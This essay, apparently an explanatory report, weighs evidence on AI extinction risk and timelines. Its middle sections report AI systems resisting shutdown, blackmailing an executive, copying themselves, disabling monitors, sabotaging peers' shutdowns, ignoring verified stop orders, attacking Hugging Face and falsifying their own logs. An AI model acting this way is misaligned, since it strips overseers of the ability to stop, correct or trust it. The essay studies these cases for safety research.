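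Palisade largely agreed. One of its researchers replied that Palisade had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that the resistance seemed to come mainly from a drive to complete the task. But telling models to put shutdown first had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. The researcher also argued that people can find a prompt to suppress almost any particular behaviour without learning where else it will appear. Palisade had found shutdown resistance quickly, on roughly its second attempt.

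The task explanation fits one result less easily. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again, and it described this as survival behaviour. In Google DeepMind's test, the threat of replacement made no difference, although by then the model had clear instructions to comply.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the tests support the theory of instrumental convergence. One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory predicts. On this view, if a clear instruction stops the behaviour, the model currently gives more weight to instructions than to finishing the task, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with some task. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to complete a particular task differs from a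 general tendency towards self-preservation, and that these tests gave evidence only of the narrower behaviour.

The reader seems right about the theory, since the coffee-fetching machine doesn't need a survival instinct either. But the researcher's distinction matters a great deal for extinction risk. Resistance that disappears when the task ends or when the operator states clear priorities is much easier to manage than resistance that persists across tasks.

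### Threats, copying and sabotage

In other tests, models could protect themselves in ways that were more harmful. In 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional business's emails. Some emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals, and it had not seen this behaviour in ordinary use.

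An instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Claude also blackmailed the executive more often when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning. This is a problem for all such experiments, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in practice.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. It gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages about its planned replacement. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2% of tests. In about 5%, it tried to disable a system that monitored it. Without the strong wording, it did so in less than 1% of tests.

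Training can reduce particular behaviours. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had cut its blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero, but later tests found other misconduct, such as secretly tampering with code. Chin concludes that the same motive had reappeared in another form, but the tests he describes don't show that blackmail and code tampering share a cause.

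### Protecting other agents

If agents resist shutdown only to finish their own tasks, they should have no reason to protect each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter, Crispino and colleagues, examined whether agents protect each other in March 2026, and researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford later tested this with groups of agents.

The Stuttgart and Oxford researchers asked their agents only to explore their surroundings and gave them no task that a shutdown would interrupt. etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) reports that, across 17 models, agents sabotaged a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs. Sabotage was more common in larger groups and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.

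These results are some of the best evidence against the view that unfinished work explains all resistance to shutdown. But they don't show that agents are consistently loyal to each other. Giving agents an unrelated task almost eliminated the sabotage, so most agents with ordinary work to do would presumably not have interfered with the shutdown. Describing the shutdown as routine also reduced sabotage considerably, while forbidding interference only partly worked. An agent with nothing to do except explore may also assume that the exercise is about its partner's imminent shutdown.

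### Requests to stop ordinary work

Most of these experiments used scenarios that researchers had invented to provoke resistance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead inserted a shutdown request into records of agents doing normal software work. The records came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and AI assistants.

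The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator. The researchers wrote six requests, including a plain order to stop, a cancelled task and a warning about the cost of the work. They inserted each request at ten points in 50 tasks or sessions from each source, running 63,000 tests in total across seven models.

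The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The table gives these rates for each model. Its last two columns come from separate tests in which the agents could not check who had sent a request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Obeyed fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
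| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The researchers made the fake requests by hiding an order to stop in files or search results that the agent read while it worked. An agent should ignore such an order, because otherwise anyone who can plant text in a file can halt its work. Qwen and Fable 5 ignored the fakes most reliably, but they were also among the most likely to ignore a genuine request they couldn't check. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution about who is giving the order, and signatures help a great deal.

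They don't solve the whole problem. Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't comply. Going by the published rates, this happened in about one test in 200. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

Agents gave different reasons for carrying on. In 39% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious, and in 22% it put the task first. In about half of those on SWE-bench, it gave no reason. Some cases barely counted as resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which may have been a mistake.

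Even if agents rarely fail to stop when told, the failures can matter when a company runs many agents. At the SWE-chat rate of 1.4%, about 14 of every 1,000 agents told to stop would not, and the operator would have to stop them another way. That is easy if the operator controls the machines, but much harder if the agents control them.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether agents complied with a request, not whether they tried to prevent one. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals that the agents received in their instructions. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might resist much harder, and this experiment would probably not reveal that.

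The SWE-chat results are still among the more realistic available. When the researchers asked other AI models to judge whether the conversations came from a test, the models rated the SWE-chat transcripts about the same as transcripts of real use, and rated the benchmark transcripts as much more like tests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without permission. They were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test in which each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible.

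METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed independent account. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, even though their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task.

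METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The agents were looking for a way to pass impossible tasks, and they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale.

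METR's main findings include nothing about agents trying to keep themselves running. Some agents even risked their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Activity on the message board declined after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR didn't know why so many ended then, so the decline doesn't show how the agents would have responded to an order to stop.

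The attack is much stronger evidence that agents will exceed their limits, cooperate on a large scale and conceal what they have done. These behaviors would all help a system avoid shutdown. But an agent willing to deceive a scorer won't necessarily deceive an operator who tells it to stop, and the ShutdownMod tests suggest that most agents stop when a trusted operator asks.

A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* online quotes a passage about one agent that, unlike others, decided not to take part and called the activity malicious. Agents in similar circumstances can therefore behave very differently.

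METR had good access, but its investigation was short. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but METR says this did not affect its important conclusions except where noted. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports OpenAI's explanation that these were research systems with reduced safeguards.

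Commentators have drawn different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" unhelpfully compares agents to people and obscures the real issues. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. These views are compatible because agents can cause serious damage without rebelling. METR itself wants deeper investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

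### Pauses and later incidents

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and it suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent bypassed limits on its internet access.

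The pauses suggest that companies can still stop a system if they know about it and run it on their own machines, but they don't show that a company would notice every problem in time.

Two incidents in October made this limitation more worrying. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes an agent working on a testing system on 3 October. OpenAI had told it not to send messages on the company's chat application, and it switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer that it had not.

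OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring. The Palisade experiments left much the same uncertainty, but these agents were doing real work. Evading monitoring could also prevent a shutdown, because an operator who receives no alert may never order the agents to stop.

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A company might still hesitate to use that ability if customers depended on the system for critical services.

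### How far models meet the shutdown condition

The shutdown condition in the METR question concerns whether models can avoid being shut down, while most of the experiments above measure how inclined they are to try when it is easy. In Palisade's tests, the agent could interfere directly with the shutdown script, and when it did, nobody tried another way to shut it down. A model that resists in 90% of such runs may be no better at escaping a determined operator than one that always complies.

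The evidence that AI systems can avoid being switched off is weaker. Some agents in the Shanghai laboratory's tests outlasted a simple automatic removal process, but METR judged in early 2026 that rogue agents inside a company couldn't withstand a serious effort to shut them down. The July attack shows that agents could by then carry out far larger coordinated operations, but the agents involved were still using computers that OpenAI controlled.

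On a strict reading, models don't meet the condition, and it is the furthest of the three from being met. A lenient evaluator could point out that the question accepts close simulations, and that agents have defeated simple shutdown mechanisms in simulations. But a script that interrupts a maths exercise is a poor simulation of an operator searching for an escaped system.

Homeland Security Newswire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and stopped all activity. To answer the METR question, evaluators would need a harder version in which the agents have a reason to continue and control several machines, and the operator keeps trying to shut them down after the first attempt fails.

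## How long until AI matches people at mental work?

The shutdown tests used today's models, but pessimists worry mostly about much more capable ones. Both groups in the 2023 study thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so the skeptics' low estimates of extinction risk don't come from doubting that such AI is possible.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". They defined this as AI having at least as great an advantage over humans as humans had over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045. The skeptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

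### When each side expects harm

Participants also estimated the chance of a bad outcome from AI, including outcomes short of extinction, in three periods.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No bad outcome in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a group median, and the person in the middle can change from row to row. The skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to 39.6%, although their median chance of no bad outcome is 70%, which would leave only 30% for those periods. The table shows roughly when each group expects a bad outcome, not any one person's view.

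The concerned group expects nearly all the danger to come this century, presumably because by 2100 people would either have suffered a disaster or learned to control powerful AI. Although Rosenberg and colleagues say the skeptics spread their probability more evenly, the skeptics' risk per century is highest between 2100 and 2200, at 12%, and then falls below 3%. The typical skeptic seems to expect the most dangerous period soon after powerful AI arrives, long before 2450.

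The concerned group was also more hopeful that by 2100 powerful AI would be in wide use and typical well-being would exceed 8 out of 10. It gave this a 38% chance, while the skeptics gave it 13.5%. The skeptics put more weight on a middling future, and on one in which people develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely. They gave that last outcome a 20.4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Overall, the skeptics expected AI to change the world less by 2100, for better or worse.

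### Reasons to expect a long wait

Some skeptics thought AI still needed fundamental breakthroughs to match people at mental work. Gus saw current systems as matching patterns, and doubted that larger versions would become independent agents. Ume, a concerned participant, agreed that more compute alone wouldn't be enough but thought developers could reach that level by cleverly combining existing methods.

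Progress since then mostly favours Ume. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from training models further after their initial training and letting them use more compute while answering. Both techniques extend existing methods. But the models still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks, so an important idea could be missing.

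The skeptics also thought AI might run out of useful training data. They expected limited gains from training AI on more text, and two of them said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. With the newer training techniques, progress depends less on new text, although Bengio and colleagues still list data among the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030.

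Another reason was the "long tail" of tasks that AI can't do. Self-driving cars handled most driving years before they could manage the rare situations that make driving hard. AI could meet the study's definition of powerful and still leave almost 5% of the kinds of mental work to people, and those might be important.

The work AI can't do limits how much it can speed up a project. Suppose AI does 95% of a project instantly, but people still need as long as before for the remaining 5%. The project then runs 20 times as fast, since 1 / 0.05 = 20. If AI can do only half the project, it can at most double the speed. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar effect in software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

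This argument helps explain why progress is slower than a demonstration suggests, but it is a weaker reason to expect a wait of centuries. A twentyfold increase in speed would still be enormous, and people might willingly do the remaining work for an AI system.

Several skeptics expected AI to take longer than forecast, as large projects usually do. Concerned participants replied that AI advances had repeatedly come earlier than expected. The skeptics' other main argument was that adoption would be slow. Blake thought people underestimate how attached others are to older technology, and Ash pointed out that anything AI invents will also take time to deploy.

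### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the adoption argument furthest. Their website, AI as Normal Technology, takes its name from an essay they published in 2025. They expect AI's effects to be profound, comparable to those of electricity, but gradual even if the technology improves quickly.

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, divides the process into four stages, using software as an example:

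1. Developers create a new ability, such as a language model that can write code.
2. Someone builds it into a product, such as a code editor.
3. Early users learn what to do with it and start making simple apps.
4. People and organisations adapt, perhaps until everyone has software made just for them.

Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A company may have to change how it works, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators before a new ability is of much use. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

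Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between deployment, when people get access to an AI ability, and diffusion, when they use it in ways that matter. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but that included uses such as transcribing notes. In 2024, only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

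Bengio and colleagues say that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, so this number can be high even if many people use AI very little.

Figures for businesses show the same difference between use and results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI in US Census surveys rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

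Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but a much weaker reason to expect a low risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were research systems in a company's own test, so they did harm without any customer adopting them. An escaped system also wouldn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise.

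The two authors treat safety as a separate question. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* reports that many people accept the pair's account of the economy but not their views on safety. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

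Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money away isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so this result weakens the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it.

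### Erdil's forecast of about twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that AI would probably take about 20 years to automate all remote work, and gave it a 30% chance of doing so within ten. Many of his colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, expected it sooner. His article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, which publishes its writers' own views rather than the organisation's.

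No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so Erdil used the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a proxy. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from jobs they could do from home. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially, but it would take centuries if it kept growing by the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023.

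He thought the most plausible path was in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% every time revenue doubled. Even a modest slowdown like this can stretch a forecast from years to decades. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the process takes seven years at a constant growth rate, but about 26 if the rate falls by 30% with each doubling.

Erdil's precedent was the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Since then, it has doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

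So far, the slowdown he expected hasn't happened. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, up 106% in a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion*. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would reach Erdil's threshold in about six years. But companies buy chips partly in the hope of future profits, so those sales don't show that AI is doing a matching amount of work. One more year of fast growth also can't rule out a collapse like the one that ended the internet boom.

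Erdil also compared the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. He assumed that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, which gives humanity a total of about 10^25. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21, roughly one two-thousandth of humanity's total. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, AI will have about ten times humanity's computing power in 20 years.

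This comparison assumes that AI needs about as much computation as a person does for the same work. Erdil thought it would need that much at first. Computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as the work gets closer to what human brains do well. They are billions of times faster at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at some multi-step tasks. Erdil acknowledged an important objection, that AI could have a large effect with far less compute if it replaced the most productive workers first.

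### Could AI speed up its own development?

AI might automate mental work much sooner if it sped up AI research. Better models would do better research, which would produce still better models. Many forecasts of rapid change depend on this feedback loop. One is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025.

Kim, a skeptic in the 2023 study, pointed out that a feedback loop doesn't have to run away. Books helped people make more books, and computers help people design better computers, but neither process ran away. Suppose each advance in AI leads to another that is half as large. The total gain is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the original advance. Progress runs away only if each advance leads to one at least as large.

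Kim also doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back, because Google could afford to hire many more but chose not to. Xander, a concerned participant, replied that talented researchers are hard to find and slow to train, while an AI system that could do their work would be easy to copy and cheap to run. Dean countered that the copies would need more data centres, which take a long time to build.

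In Erdil's version of this objection, research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need compute. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress in AI software would run ten times as fast for at least a few months without a large increase in compute. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think the main obstacles lie outside the AI system, where better software can't remove them. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

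One of the study's forecasting questions, closely related to this dispute, was whether by 2030 an AI system would, without being asked, write and release software that was better at writing AI software. Pascal, in the concerned group, gave this a 75% chance, and the skeptic Ash gave it 10%. Learning the answer would reduce their disagreement by about a fifth on average.

AI companies now report that their models do a substantial part of their research:

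- **Anthropic:** *When AI builds itself* (2026) says Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
- **OpenAI:** In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene.

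Judging by these figures, Claude seems to be a useful assistant, but research is still well short of a loop that runs by itself. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, and the remaining 10% would include waiting for experiments.

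Independent evidence supports this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents failed in scientific judgement, which the companies' counts of code don't measure.

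Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities doesn't show a runaway loop either. The best score has risen much faster since April 2024 than it did before, but at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year. An early loop might not show up yet, because a new model takes months to train. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising as it did between February and August, the index should become a much better test for a loop within a year or two.

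### What time horizons show

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend for predicting what AI agents will be able to do. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR had first reported 137 minutes for GPT-5, and the figure rose because METR revised its tasks. A correction in March 2026 then cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

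METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't say how far the best models have passed that point or whether the trend has sped up.

The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates, including one in Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months. The difference matters a lot if the trend continues. The table starts from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

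| Task length for a person | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| A working month | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |

Even on the slower trend, agents would reach year-long software tasks by 2030, which is probably the strongest argument for short timelines. But a time horizon doesn't measure whether AI can do a job, because a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour, at a time when METR's figures had already reached several hours.

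METR's tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to score. Many jobs depend on knowing what a client really wants, or on noticing that the goal should change. Agents may get better at such work as fast as they do at METR's tasks, but the time horizon doesn't measure that.

### How earlier forecasts fared

People have been predicting human-level AI for decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted it would arrive in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, gave a median date of 2050.

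Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* explains that Kurzweil made his forecast with a simple calculation. He put the brain's power at about 10^16 operations a second, ten times Erdil's figure, and worked out when computers would become cheap enough to match it. His date of 2029 looks far more plausible now than it did in 1999. By contrast, Frey and Osborne judged in 2013 that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency, and later systems that learn from data proved them wrong.

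Forecasts of AI's effects on society have often been worse than forecasts of the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor credit Kokotajlo with an "eerily accurate" 2021 forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2026. He has acknowledged that his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. This gives some support to both sides, because the technology arrived on time without most of the social changes he predicted.

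The best test so far comes from the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
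| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, ten years later than it did. The experts' forecast was closer but also too late. These four surprises are probably weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, since they all came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

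Forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. These technologies require factories and equipment, so the skeptics' warnings about slow deployment would have been more useful for predicting their progress than for predicting AI test scores.

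Across resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A simple rule that extended current trends did better than the typical individual, which supports the pessimists' use of trends for forecasts a few years ahead. But forecasters who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about long-term risks as the others, so the superforecasters' mistakes about AI aren't good evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are too low.

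### Why current forecasts range from 2028 to 2050

Some people at AI companies expect dramatic progress within a few years. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60% that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

Even *AI 2027* is less definite than its title suggests. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors tried to describe what they thought most likely, and left open whether their dates were medians or modes. When a forecast allows for long delays, the most likely year (the mode) can come well before the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened (the median).

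Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a site where volunteers make predictions, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The forecast dates differ by more than 20 years, largely because the forecasts are about different achievements.

| Forecast | Median date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests with no physical task |
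| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | AI passes harder tests, including assembling a model car |
| Erdil, April 2025 | About 2045 | AI automates all remote work |
| Panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Panel's experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | The same |

The panel's definition is especially demanding because it requires AI to overtake people in every occupation. Just one occupation where AI still lags would delay the date, even if AI had overtaken people in most of the others years earlier. A person could therefore consistently expect AI to pass the easier Metaculus tests in 2028 and the panel's in 2050.

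The panel's dates also apply only if AI reaches this level before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. Someone who gave both median answers would see only a 40% chance of reaching it by 2050. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Extinction risk may depend less on when AI can do every occupation than on which abilities it gains first. A system that was excellent at hacking, deception and AI research could be dangerous even if it were still mediocre at legal work. Pessimists can therefore accept that AI will take a long time to meet the panel's definition and still expect a crisis much earlier.

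The panel's superforecasters expected AI to reach this level slightly sooner than its experts did. Most of the skeptics of 2023 were also superforecasters, though not the same people, and they put AI's displacement of humans in 2450. If the newer forecasts are a fair guide to the skeptics' views, most of that delay comes after AI can outthink people and before it can take control of the physical world.

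## Why might capable robots take longer than capable software?

The skeptics explained that delay partly by the need for capable robots. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, they argued that AI powerful enough to cause extinction would require significant advances in robotics, which they thought unlikely by 2100. Ash, a skeptic, doubted most extinction scenarios without "crazy advancement in robotics", perhaps because Ash knew too well how hard it can be to keep machines running. Some concerned participants replied that an AI system could act through people or computer networks instead.

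Robots in 2026 are far behind software, especially at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places, and prominent roboticists expect general-purpose robots to take much longer than their makers claim. But money, better sensors and practice could reduce most of the known obstacles over years or decades, so 2100 looks too late an estimate for when capable robots will arrive.

### The study's robotics question

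For one of the study's 37 forecasting questions, participants estimated the chance that, by 1 January 2030, an AI system would have general robotic abilities of the kind needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, as sold around 2021, or something equivalent. The system could use any motors and grippers that suited the job, but it had to follow instructions that a person could read, work on its own and do the job satisfactorily. A single demonstration would be enough. Rosenberg and colleagues took the wording from Metaculus.

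| Median answer | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" by 2030 | 20% | 5% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe after a "yes" | 25% | 0.20% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe after a "no" | 20% | 0.12% |

The concerned participants all agreed that a "yes" would make them more worried. Learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between the median pair of opponents by 2.8%, about half as much as the METR question would.

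The skeptics' answers seem odd because they thought extinction would require advanced robots, yet they would barely react to one. Flint, who listed the need for "major physical penetration in our lives" among the skeptics' best arguments, gave the model car a 75% chance. Flint's forecast of catastrophe would have stayed at 1.1% either way.

The likely reason is that the test is too easy. A team could pass it by filming one success after a hundred failures, and a robot that builds a toy car at a bench is far less capable than robots that could run mines and power stations, which seem closer to what the skeptics had in mind. None of the 37 questions covered robots after 2030, so the study doesn't show how likely the skeptics thought such robots were by 2100.

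Flint's optimism about the model car also affects how the question divides people. Yael, a concerned participant, gave a "yes" a 33% chance and would have raised their forecast from 17.5% to 21% if it happened. The study uses a compromise between Yael's and Flint's probabilities, about 55%, and so gives a "yes" more weight than Yael did. With that weighting, learning the answer would widen the disagreement between the two by about 10% on average.

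### Moravec's paradox

Rosenberg and colleagues connect the skeptics' view to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than the perception and movement that people find effortless. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, grasping and balancing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills extremely efficient. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people do it slowly and with effort, which makes it easier for a machine to outperform them.

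Another explanation is that people can't describe their physical skills. A teacher can write out the steps of long division, and a programmer can turn them into code. But nobody can write down how hard to squeeze a wet glass, because the brain makes those adjustments without conscious thought. For the same reason, libraries and websites contain many examples of reasoning but almost no record of how much force people apply with their fingers.

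Trial and error is also slower and more damaging in physical work. A chess program can lose a million games against itself overnight with few consequences, while a robot practises in real time, wears out its joints and may break whatever it is holding.

These explanations are plausible, but the paradox is an observation about past machines rather than a law. Recognising objects in photographs was once hard for machines, but systems that learn from data have become very good at it. If evolution were the whole explanation, vision should have remained as hard for machines as touch. Vision probably improved faster because the internet had billions of photographs to learn from.

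### How today's robots learn

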